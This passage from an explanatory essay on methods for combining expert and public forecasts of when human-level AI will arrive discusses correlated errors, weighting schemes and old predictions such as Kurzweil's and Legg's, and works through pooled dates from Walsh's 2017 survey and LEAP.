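As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero. The first part, σ²ρ, stays the same however many people answer, because it comes from mistakes they share. The table shows the typical error of the average when each person alone would be off by 20 years.

| Correlation between people | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
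| 0.1 | 20 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand forecasts is only slightly more accurate than the average of three independent ones. Going from 100 people to 1,000 makes the average more accurate by about a month. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would give a more accurate average than the thousand.

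A group of weaker forecasters can therefore beat a group of stronger ones. If five people are each off by 20 years and their errors are independent, their average is off by 8.9 years. If five experts are each off by only 15 years but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is off by 11.6 years. Mannes and colleagues credit the psychologist Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that the accuracy of an average depends on both expertise and independence. This is the best mathematical argument for listening to outsiders, but it works only if the outsiders' errors are independent of each other.

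A survey can't show how independent its respondents' errors are. The spread of answers depends on σ²(1 − ρ), the variance of the part of the error that differs between people. The shared part moves everyone's answer by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread. For example, a shared error could make each of a thousand dates scattered over a century 30 years later. Measuring ρ requires comparing the same people's errors on many questions with known answers.

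Organisers can at least avoid making respondents' forecasts more alike. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a study of Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. The less each person knew about the others' estimates, the more accurate the average was. AI timeline surveys mostly collect answers privately, which helps, but a respondent who remembers the date published after the last round isn't independent of the people who answered it.

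### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes made equal weights respectable by showing that they often predict new cases about as well as carefully fitted weights. He studied formulas that predict an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several pieces of information. Mannes and colleagues cite Robert Clemen's 1989 review of research on combining forecasts among several showing that simple averages or medians do as well as or better than more complicated methods.

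Equal weights often produce more accurate forecasts than weights estimated from data, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. It's a puzzle because the best weights can't, by definition, be worse than equal ones. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that in a comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson, the most accurate weighting schemes were often those using "little or no data adaptivity".

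 In other words, schemes that barely adjusted the weights to past results tended to win.

The usual explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated, and the estimates are noisy. In the earlier example of two groups with independent errors of 10 and 15 years, the best non-expert weight is 31%. An analyst who doesn't know this has to estimate it from questions with known answers. With five such questions, and errors that follow a bell curve, the estimate will fall between 11% and 61% about 80% of the time, and one analyst in ten would give the less accurate group more than 61% of the weight. With 40 questions, the range narrows to between 23% and 40%. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis with showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

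Getting the weights slightly wrong also costs very little. The extra squared error is:

V(w) − V(w*) = (w − w*)²(v_E + v_N − 2c)

In the example, any non-expert weight from 12% to 50% gives a typical error between 8.3 and 9.0 years. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly concludes that, for forecasts in general, two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before their accuracy differs meaningfully. Arguing about whether the public should get 20% or 30% is therefore mostly a waste of time. But if a thousand members of the public get 91% of the weight because they outnumber the experts, the typical error rises to 13.7 years, well above the experts' own 10 years.

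This research supports weighting experts equally with one another better than it supports weighting the public equally with experts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* explains that Smith and Wallis's argument applies when the best weights are close to equal. If the public's typical error were 30 years and the experts' 10, with independent errors, the best weight for the public would be 10%, and giving the public half the weight would raise the combined forecast's typical error to 15.8 years. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a trade-off in which equal weights don't account for real differences in skill, while estimated weights add noise. The larger the difference in skill, the more noise is worth accepting.

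Equal weights do have one great practical advantage for HLMI, which is that they don't require any outcomes.

### Averaging a few good judges

Mannes and colleagues show why it is risky for an organiser to rely on the best forecaster alone instead of weighting everyone. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005, but in the next six months he came 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

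Some researchers recommend ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few, usually three to six. They tested this on laboratory studies, with about 31,700 estimates of things like temperatures and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts of US economic indicators by professional economists. The small groups consistently beat the person with the best record so far and did at least as well as the whole panel.

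A small group of more skilled forecasters can match a large crowd because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. If each person is off by 20 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging three people reduces the error to 14.6 years, five to 13.3, and a thousand to 11.0. The five wouldn't need much extra skill to match the thousand.

People tend to underestimate how much averaging forecasts reduces error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters whose average errors in predicting attendance at film screenings were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked how far off the average of their forecasts would be. Most said 30. If the errors are unbiased and independent and follow a bell curve, the answer is about 15.

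A test on Metaculus data found less benefit from selecting people. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, written by someone who worked for Metaculus, recalculated the site's forecasts on up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions using only the 5 to 30 participants with the best reputation scores. These small groups almost always did worse than everyone together. Removing the 5 to 30 participants with the worst scores also made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

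This doesn't show that adding the general public would help. People who forecast on Metaculus for fun are already an unusual crowd. New users also start with a low reputation score, so removing the lowest scorers may mostly have removed newcomers. A large crowd also updates its forecasts more often, which is an advantage on questions that stay open for months. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets with polls, finds that elite forecasters do better in both and recommends small, select crowds. The disagreement is probably about how to identify good forecasters and how much better than the rest they have to be, and both depend on the crowd you start with.

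It is hard to decide how to rank people for HLMI forecasts. Their accuracy on short-term AI forecasts is the best available substitute for a real track record, and credentials are a weaker one. Mannes and colleagues warn that people often mistake confidence and talkativeness for expertise. This is a particular problem with futurists, who are often well known because they make confident predictions. Five famous forecasters could easily be less accurate than five researchers chosen at random.

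### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen developed a rule that rewards people for improving the group's forecast rather than for being accurate themselves. For a yes-or-no event, they give the group a score of:

S = 100 − 100(o − m)²

Here m is the group's average probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 75. They then remove one person, recalculate the score, and see how much it changes. A person's contribution is the average of this difference over all the events they forecast:

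Cⱼ = average of (S with person j − S without person j)

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. Their average is 60%, which scores 84. Without the first person, the average falls to 45%, which scores 69.75, so that person contributed +14.25. By the same calculation, the second contributed −3.75 and the third −7. Someone who always repeats the group's average contributes nothing, however accurate the group is.

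To combine new forecasts, Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions. They tested this on forecasts of 104 current events by the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten. The weighted forecast scored 88.3 on average, compared with 83.7 for the plain average of the same people's forecasts, so weighting closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Giving equal weight to the 220 people with positive contributions achieved more than half of that improvement.

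Weighting people by their own past scores got 77.4, which was worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters are mostly right together or wrong together, so individual scores don't separate them well. Contributions separate them better because they reward people who were right when most of the group was wrong.

The rule also has limits, since no choice of weights can help if nobody in a group knows anything useful about the question. When Budescu and Chen applied weights from earlier events to 90 new ones, the forecasts improved overall but got worse for events about the economy. In a second study, which used professional forecasts for Europe, the weights improved the forecasts of inflation. For economic growth, even the weighted forecast scored lower than one that gave all seven possible ranges the same probability.

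The second study also gives evidence on how far forecasting skill carries over from one question to another. In that study, 41% of the forecasters made a positive contribution on one of the two indicators, inflation and growth, but not on the other. Those indicators are much more alike than next year's benchmark scores and the arrival of HLMI.

### Testing people on other questions

Contribution weights need a history of resolved forecasts. Roger Cooke's method avoids this requirement by adding test questions whose answers the organisers know but the respondents don't. People get more weight if the true answers fall inside their stated ranges about as often as their stated confidence implies, and if those ranges are narrow. Budescu and Chen cite comparisons by Clemen and by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, in which this method generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert.

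But they also cite a warning from Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that weights based on test questions tend to concentrate on a few people, which can go badly wrong if the test questions aren't much like the real one. That mismatch is the main danger for HLMI. An organiser could ask about unpublished benchmark results or last quarter's spending on data centres, but someone could know all of that and still have no idea when machines will do every task.

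When AI is advancing quickly, both Cooke's method and contribution weights can also give high weight to people who are habitually optimistic rather than skilled, so the test questions should include some things AI was slow to achieve.

Researchers can already partly test whether these rules work for a distant event. LEAP, for instance, has repeated forecasts from the same people, so its organisers could calculate weights from questions that resolved within six months and see whether they improve forecasts made two or three years ahead. If the weights no longer help at three years, there is little reason to expect them to help at fifteen. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI would need to follow individual respondents over time to use contribution weights in the same way, but it could add test questions to its next round.

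### What Metaculus and Epoch AI do

Metaculus displays a Community Prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts that gives newer ones more weight. An AI researcher and a teenager who forecast on the same day therefore count about equally. This is close to equal weighting by person, though only among people who chose to take part. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones too much.

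Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, this weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction (lower is better). It mostly beat the alternatives in the test of small groups described above. But it also pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100%, according to Metaculus's analysis of its AI forecasts, so the weights may not fully explain its better results.

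Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, chose the weights for its January 2023 review of AI timelines by judgment. Eight staff members rated how likely each of five sources was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them.

| Source | Forecasters | Median year | Average weight | Range among staff |
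|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team with strong forecasting records | 8 | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 314 | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra, author of a report on the computing power AGI needs | 1 | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Holden Karnofsky, who wrote essays on AI timelines | 1 | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers | 738 | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

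The published researchers got the least weight. One member of Samotsvety counted about as much as 460 of them. Epoch AI says most of its staff knew and trusted the two forecasting sources but disagreed with each other about the researchers, partly because of the survey's method. These are reasonable considerations, but trust based on familiarity also lets in an analyst's bias. For example, staff who liked Cotra's report tended to give her personal forecast more weight too.

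The choice of weights made only a modest difference to Epoch AI's combined forecast, because most of the sources gave fairly similar forecasts. The original weights gave a 57% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050. Weighting the five sources equally gives about 53%. Giving the researchers half the weight, and reducing the others in proportion, gives about 49%.

The sources also weren't independent. A commenter on *literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a forum post about the review, assumes that the Metaculus forecast already reflects the others. If so, Cotra's view counted twice, once directly and once through Metaculus users who had read her work. The sources didn't all forecast the same event either. Samotsvety was asked about a machine passing a very demanding Turing test, and the researchers about HLMI, so the weights partly reflect a choice of definition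 as well as a judgment about the forecasters.

### Do superforecasters need a technical model of AI?

Epoch AI's trust in skilled forecasters is controversial. Critics argue that forecasting AGI requires a detailed idea of how researchers might build it, and that most superforecasters don't have one. Elections and wars have long histories, so a generalist can start from how often similar events have happened, but AGI has no such history. A generalist who looks for one may settle on the many failed predictions of AI and conclude that the latest progress is more hype. On this view, adding more people without a detailed idea of how AGI might be built to the average only dilutes the forecasts of the few who have one.

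Defenders reply that superforecasters can read the same surveys and arguments as the experts, and are skilled at judging between them. Metaculus cites Tetlock's finding that combined forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. This shows that inside knowledge doesn't guarantee better forecasts, although some of the advantage may have come from combining many people's answers rather than from individual skill. Defenders also point out that a technical model can be detailed and wrong. Experts with such models disagree by decades, so most of their models must be misleading about the date.

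Both sides have a point, but which matters more depends on the question. When hospitals will adopt AI depends on regulation, costs and politics, which a good generalist may well judge better than a machine-learning researcher. But in the usual HLMI question, respondents are asked to ignore adoption and assume that science continues without major disruption. This removes much of what generalists are good at judging and leaves a question about what machines will be able to do. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for HLMI than for most questions about AI's effects.

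Experts made better AI forecasts than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but that is only weak evidence and doesn't justify ignoring superforecasters. A survey could test whether technical knowledge improves AI forecasts, as critics claim, by asking every superforecaster a few technical questions about current AI systems. If those who answer correctly also make better AI forecasts, the organisers can give extra weight to people with technical knowledge instead of marking down the whole group.

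## Whether to include one person's early guess

In a 1999 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges talking to it couldn't tell it from a human. People still quote this date alongside survey results. The weights discussed so far are for groups of people who answer the same question at about the same time, so an analyst can't use them to decide how to treat a single old prediction.

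An early guess can be one that somebody made long ago, like Kurzweil's, so this year's headlines can't have influenced it. It can also be somebody's first guess, made before they saw anyone else's, even if that was this morning. The rest of the group can't have influenced that kind of guess. A guess can have either advantage without the other.

### How far one answer moves the date

If n people give dates with a mean of m, adding one more date x moves the mean by:

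(x − m)/(n + 1)

Suppose 100 answers average 2060. Adding a guess of 2029 makes the mean about 0.3 years earlier (31/101), and adding a guess of 3000 makes it about nine years later (940/101). The median moves no further than the neighbouring answer. With 100 answers, it lies halfway between the 50th and the 51st. Adding a guess earlier than the 50th makes the 50th answer the new median, no matter how much earlier the guess is.

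One early guess barely moves a linear pool either. If one person among 101 is certain that HLMI will have arrived by the combined date, the pooled probability for that year rises from 50% to 50.5%. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the pooled forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the one person makes the date three months earlier. Among the survey's 1,714 respondents, the effect would be about five days.

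A short list is different. The last two columns below start from five quoted predictions: 2035, 2045, 2055, 2070 and 2095.

| Date added | Mean of 100 answers | Mean of the five | Median of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2060 | 2060 | 2055 |
| 2029 | 2059.7 | 2054.8 | 2050 |
| 3000 | 2069.3 | 2216.7 | 2062.5 |

One early guess now moves the median by five years, so whoever chooses the names largely determines the date. In a comment on the forum post *Timelines to Transformative AI*, the person who compiled its list of individual predictions describes how they chose the names. They began with well-known people, noticed that the dates leaned heavily one way, suspected that their method favoured short timelines, and looked for the economist Robin Hanson's view to balance the list. This was an honest attempt at balance, but adding someone because of the answer you expect from them is also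 a way of choosing the result.

### Three early dates

Kurzweil's prediction is unusually well documented. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he traces it to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and says he repeated it in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the 2005 version, in which computers pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". In *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), Kurzweil also set out rules for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the date. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil didn't claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long run of dubious claims.

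But his date is for the Turing test, which a machine could pass without being able to do every job. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the terms of the bet. Someone can agree with them and still expect HLMI in 2042, the combined date from the latest round of the researchers' survey (December 2024). Listing that date alongside Kurzweil's 2029 implies a disagreement that may not exist.

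Shane Legg's date is harder to pin down. In December 2009, shortly before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that he had spent ten years predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he had only worked out his beliefs more carefully and hadn't become more pessimistic.

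TIME reports that he was a software engineer who had read Kurzweil's book when he first made the prediction. Newspapers now quote it as the view of a DeepMind co-founder, which gives a guess he made as an outsider to AI research an expert's authority. In October 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had formed his view around 2001, two years later than the 2009 post implies. The discrepancy needn't be dishonest, but it shows why a record from the time is better than a recollection.

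Legg has kept giving the year 2028, but what he means by it has changed. In 2009 it was the mean of his forecast. In a 2011 interview it was the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, and Fortune (2025) describes it as the "median forecast" he has given for decades. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (December 2025) reports an interview in which 2028 is the 50% date for an AI that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which is the closer match to HLMI, would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects it three to six years later, in about 2031 to 2034.

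The late end of his forecast moved too. In 2009 he left at most a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036, but in the 2011 interview he gave 2050 as the year by which AGI was 90% likely.

A forecast should change as time passes, even if its author never revisits it. At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, its median is about 2027, and it gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving by October 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, those earlier dates are ruled out and the median of what remains is about 2031, so someone who believed the 2011 forecast and has learned nothing else since should no longer say 2028.

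Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, once gave a date for the singularity that was more a goal than a forecast. Around 2001 he wrote that he had a "target date" for the singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. He wanted it to happen in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him $100 million a year. He had no academic standing, and Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that he never attended college.

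Armstrong and Sotala classify plans like this as conditional predictions, meaning predictions that a plan will succeed if someone carries it out. Nobody gave Yudkowsky the money his plan required, so the lack of a singularity by the end of 2005 is weak evidence about his judgment. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. At least one list of singularity predictions has included his 2005 date anyway.

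### What an old guess can add

The best argument for old guesses is that today's forecasters share mistakes. If they are all overreacting to the latest models, a guess made in 1999 at least doesn't have that problem. Suppose a panel of current forecasters is typically off by 10 years and an old guess by 25, with independent errors. The typical error is then smallest when the old guess gets 14% of the weight, far more than the 1% it would get as one of 101 equally weighted guesses. At 14%, the typical error would fall from 10 years to 9.3.

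The benefit disappears once the correlation between the two errors reaches 0.4, and there is good reason to expect some correlation because today's forecasters have had 27 years to read Kurzweil. Legg certainly read Kurzweil's book, and took from it the argument that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Including both men's dates therefore partly counts the same argument twice.

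Old guesses aren't influenced by current fashion, but for the same reason they miss all the evidence that has appeared since. Someone writing in 1999 knew nothing about today's language models or which problems would turn out to be easy.

Some of the predicted dates have already passed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work by 1985, I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Hans Moravec's date of 2010. Averaging these with Kurzweil's 2029 gives 2006, which is useless as a forecast. But if the analyst drops the three that failed, Kurzweil's date remains only because it hasn't arrived yet. I can't see a way to include old point predictions that avoids both problems.

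An early guess can be hard to interpret because of its wording. The science fiction writer and academic Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "within thirty years" we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Many people would record this as a prediction of 2023. A commenter on *Deep Dive* (2023), an article about the essay, objects that Vinge gave a deadline rather than a date, and guesses that he was about 75% confident of it. If so, his median was earlier than 2023. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) similarly says that some people predict the year when AI becomes more likely than not, while others predict the year when it seems almost certain. Vinge's wording also allows for superhuman intelligence to arrive later than the means to create it.

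Finally, people remember the guesses that now look good. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, including survey results. If 1,300 dates were spread evenly over a century, 65 would fall within any five-year period. Whenever human-level AI arrives, dozens of people will have been nearly right, some of them for bad reasons. An analyst who starts from the famous, nearly correct guesses can't tell which ones had good reasons behind them.

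### Early predictions as a group

People often object to old guesses because the pioneers of AI were absurdly optimistic. The published predictions that AI Impacts cleaned up give this some support. All six from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (½)⁶, or 1.6%. That's suggestive, but six people in a small field may well have influenced each other. Later predictions show little trend, with a correlation of only 0.13 between when people made a prediction and how many years away they put AI.

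A poll from the same period gives a very different picture. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, collected in 1972. His article shows the results only as a graph. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the numbers for computers with adult human-level intelligence:

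| Years away | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

Of the 63 who answered, 46 (73%) chose 50 years or more. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was longer than the median in almost every later survey, which was usually 30 to 40 years. She notes that the options were coarse, so someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. The dates that 37 respondents chose have now passed, and the other 26 could still be right.

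Simon's famous prediction of 20 years was a minority opinion by 1972, when only 17 of the 63 people polled chose 20 years or less. Grace counts eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection, so the poll has nearly six times as many people as all the quotable statements together. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives little detail about the method and that it's unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Michie also wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. Still, the poll is a better guide than the quotations to what people thought in the early 1970s.

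### People who volunteer a date

The poll and the quotations may differ partly because of who speaks publicly. To measure this, AI Impacts compared surveys with published statements by similar kinds of people. In four comparisons, the statements had a single median to compare with the survey's.

| Survey | Kind of people | Statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
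| Kruel interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Survey dates were about ten years later than statement dates on average. In three other comparisons, the statements had only a range of medians, and the survey median fell within it. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at roughly a decade here, and at less than a decade in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Both are rough estimates. The groups don't match exactly, and the Kruel interviews count as both surveys and statements. The true gap could be larger, because the dates recorded for statements tend to be too late.

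Volunteered dates are early partly because an imminent event is more alarming than a distant one, which gives people more reason to write or publish a book about it. Record-keeping also favors early dates. An earlier version of the collection included Kurzweil's side of the 2029 bet as a prediction but omitted Kapor's, because Kapor had only said that something wouldn't happen.

AI Impacts also describes a subtler version. Ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. If the ten expect AI in 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, their average is 2050, but the five who mention it average 2025, even though nobody lied or left anything out on purpose.

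In the collection, the correlation between people's age and how far away they put AI is almost exactly zero (−0.017). This gives no support to the suspicion some people have that futurists choose dates within their own lifetimes.

It would be a mistake to add ten years to Kurzweil's 2029 to correct for his having volunteered the date. The ten years is a difference between group medians, and the four comparisons behind it range from −2 to +23 years. The difference is a reason to trust volunteered dates less than survey answers and to keep the two in separate columns.

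### First guesses made in private

The case for including a private first guess is much stronger. Ana, Ben and Cleo, from the earlier example, privately gave 2035, 2045 and 2090, with a mean of about 2057. Suppose Cleo hears the other two dates, feels out of place and changes her answer to 2060. The mean falls to about 2047, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Ana and Ben now influence the result twice, once through their own answers and once through Cleo's.

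If Ana and Ben had told Cleo why they expected HLMI so soon, her new answer might be better than her old one. People can also guess carelessly at first, misread the question, or not know the past figures. So a survey should collect a first answer in private, share facts and arguments without showing anyone's dates, and then ask again. It should use the second answer, and compare it with the first to see how much the discussion changed it.

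Research on repeated guesses suggests that a person's first answer may still be useful. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Asking again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking a second person, and asking again after three weeks gave about a third. If nothing relevant has changed between the two answers, an organiser could therefore average them and count the result as one person's forecast.

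Vul and Pashler's result doesn't justify averaging a person's 1999 forecast with their 2026 one. The study's questions had fixed answers, and its participants weren't following decades of news about them. A person's latest forecast can already include whatever was right about the first, as well as everything they've learned since.

### A test for including a guess

An analyst should include a single person's guess only if it was written down and dated at the time. The person must have described an event close enough to the one in the survey, and stated or clearly implied how likely they thought it was. "AI will obviously exist by 2100" does not qualify, because it gives only an upper limit on the date.

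The analyst must also choose the person without considering what date they gave or how good it looks now. The easiest way is to write down a rule first, such as including everyone who has led an AI lab with more than 100 staff, and then look up all of their forecasts, including the dull ones. A rule that includes Kurzweil because he bet on 2029 must also include Kapor, who bet against him.

Each person should have one entry, their latest view. AI Impacts' ten-year limit on repeat predictions makes sense for studying how opinions changed over decades. It is too lenient for a current combined date, because someone who has repeated the same prediction every eleven years since 1980 would be counted five times. If the person is alive, the analyst can ask them the survey question. If they have died or won't answer, their old date belongs in a history of predictions and not in the average.

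By this test, Kurzweil's guess of 2029 can go into a forecast of when AI will pass the Turing test, if he still holds it and says how likely he thinks it is, but not into a forecast of HLMI. Legg's original guess of 2025 is excluded. His guess of 2028 can go into a forecast of minimal AGI, but he would have to answer the survey's own question to be included in a forecast of HLMI. Yudkowsky's guess of 2005 fails almost every part of the test.

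The same rules apply to an unknown amateur. If they wrote down a clear forecast last month and a rule set in advance would have picked them, their guess counts as one answer from their group, with the same weight as any other member's. If the list has only five or six names, the analyst should publish the combined date with and without each person, because any one of them could shift it by several years.

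## Computing and reporting the combined date

Once an analyst has chosen the groups and the weights, finding the combined date takes only a little arithmetic. Walsh's 2017 survey is a good example because its experts and non-experts answered the same question at the same time, yet gave answers 22 years apart. The dates calculated below illustrate the method and aren't a current forecast. The survey answers are almost ten years old, and the non-experts were all readers of a single article about AI.

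### Pooling Walsh's groups step by step

The survey gives three points on each group's curve, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. These were 2035, 2061 and 2109 for the AI experts; 2033, 2065 and 2118 for the robotics experts; and 2026, 2039 and 2060 for the readers.

The first step is to join each group's points with straight lines. Between two known points, with probability p₁ in year t₁ and p₂ in year t₂, the probability in year t is:

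F(t) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁)(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

The year 2049 lies between the AI experts' 10% and 50% points, so their probability is 10 + 40 × 14/26 = 31.5%. It lies between the readers' 50% and 90% points, so the readers' probability is 50 + 40 × 10/21 = 69.0%.

The second step is to take the weighted average. If AI experts and readers each get half the weight, the pooled probability is 48.6% for 2048 and 50.3% for 2049. The pooled curve therefore crosses 50% just before 2049, which is the combined date.

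If every person gets one vote, the robotics experts are included too. The 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers get 23.6%, 11.9% and 64.5% of the weight. Their probabilities for 2046 are 26.9%, 26.3% and 63.3%. The weighted average is 48.6% in 2045 and 50.3% in 2046, so the combined date is 2046, the first year the average reaches 50%.

The next table leaves the robotics experts out again and varies the readers' weight.

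| Readers' weight | AI experts' weight | Combined date | Years earlier than AI experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2061 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 2058 | 3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2055 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2049 | 12 |
| 100% | 0% | 2039 | 22 |

Each extra 10% of weight for the readers makes the date about two or three years earlier. A weighted average of the two groups' dates would give nearly the same results (for example, 2050 instead of 2049 when each group gets half the weight), because the two curves are about equally steep in the relevant range. The average can be far off when one group is much less certain than the other.

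Treating robotics experts as a third group with equal weight makes the combined date 2053. Merging them with the AI experts, so that the two kinds of expert share half the weight, makes it 2049 again. Both calculations weight the groups equally, so the four-year difference comes entirely from whether robotics experts count as a separate group.

### How solid are these dates?

Some of the assumptions hardly affect the dates. Replacing the straight lines with pieces of a bell curve's cumulative curve changes each date in the table by less than a year. Walsh gives the number of readers as 548 in one place and 473 in another, and using 473 moves the one-person-one-vote date only from 2046 to 2047.

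The answer options matter more. Respondents had to choose from a short list of years with nothing between 2050 and 2075. The AI experts' date of 2061 is an interpolation across that gap, so their true middle answer could be almost anywhere in those 25 years. The half-and-half date would be 2045 if that answer were 2050, and 2051 if it were 2075. Pooling reduces the problem because the experts get only half the weight.

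The method is also unreliable at the ends of the curves. The readers' last known point is 90% in 2060, and the published medians don't show how quickly their probability rises after that. The half-and-half forecast could therefore reach 75% anywhere from 2061 to 2073, depending on what one assumes about that rise.

A curve drawn through group medians describes a typical member of the group but doesn't show how much the members disagree. Averaging everyone's individual curves (a linear pool), as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI does, might put the 50% point in a different year, but it requires each person's answers.

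### The opposite direction with LEAP

In the 2017 survey, giving each person one vote produces a combined date 15 years earlier than the experts' date. The same rule would produce a date later than the experts' for LEAP's 2026 question about eight-hour software tasks. The median answers to that question were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

LEAP has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, so the public would have 78% of the votes if everyone counted equally. Not everyone answers every survey, but this barely changes the shares. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey, which would give the public 75%.

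The combined date would therefore move from the experts' 2030 towards the public's 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives each group's median for this question but not how widely the answers varied, which is only enough to calculate bounds. If each median is the year when that group's curve crosses 50%, the earliest crossing is in 2028 and the latest is in 2037, so any weighted average of the three curves must cross 50% between those years. An average of only the experts' and the public's curves must cross between 2030 and 2037.

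If each respondent has one vote, the experts and superforecasters together have 22% of the weight. Their curve is between 50% and 100% at the combined date, so the public's curve must be between 36% and 50% for the pool to be at 50%. The combined date therefore depends on how long before 2037 the public's curve passes 36%. It will be close to 2037 if most of the public expects the milestone within a year or two of that year, but it could be several years earlier if the public's answers are scattered over decades.

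Anyone with the individual answers could combine them better. When LEAP's experts give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and take a weighted average of the curves. They warn that the results are less reliable at the extremes, where the curve extends beyond the numbers the person gave. Across the questions they pooled this way, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A report that gives only the median expert's answer omits both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

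### Curves and averages

An analyst who focuses on weights may overlook choices that affect the combined date more. Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey of AI researchers helps identify these choices because it changes one part of the calculation at a time.

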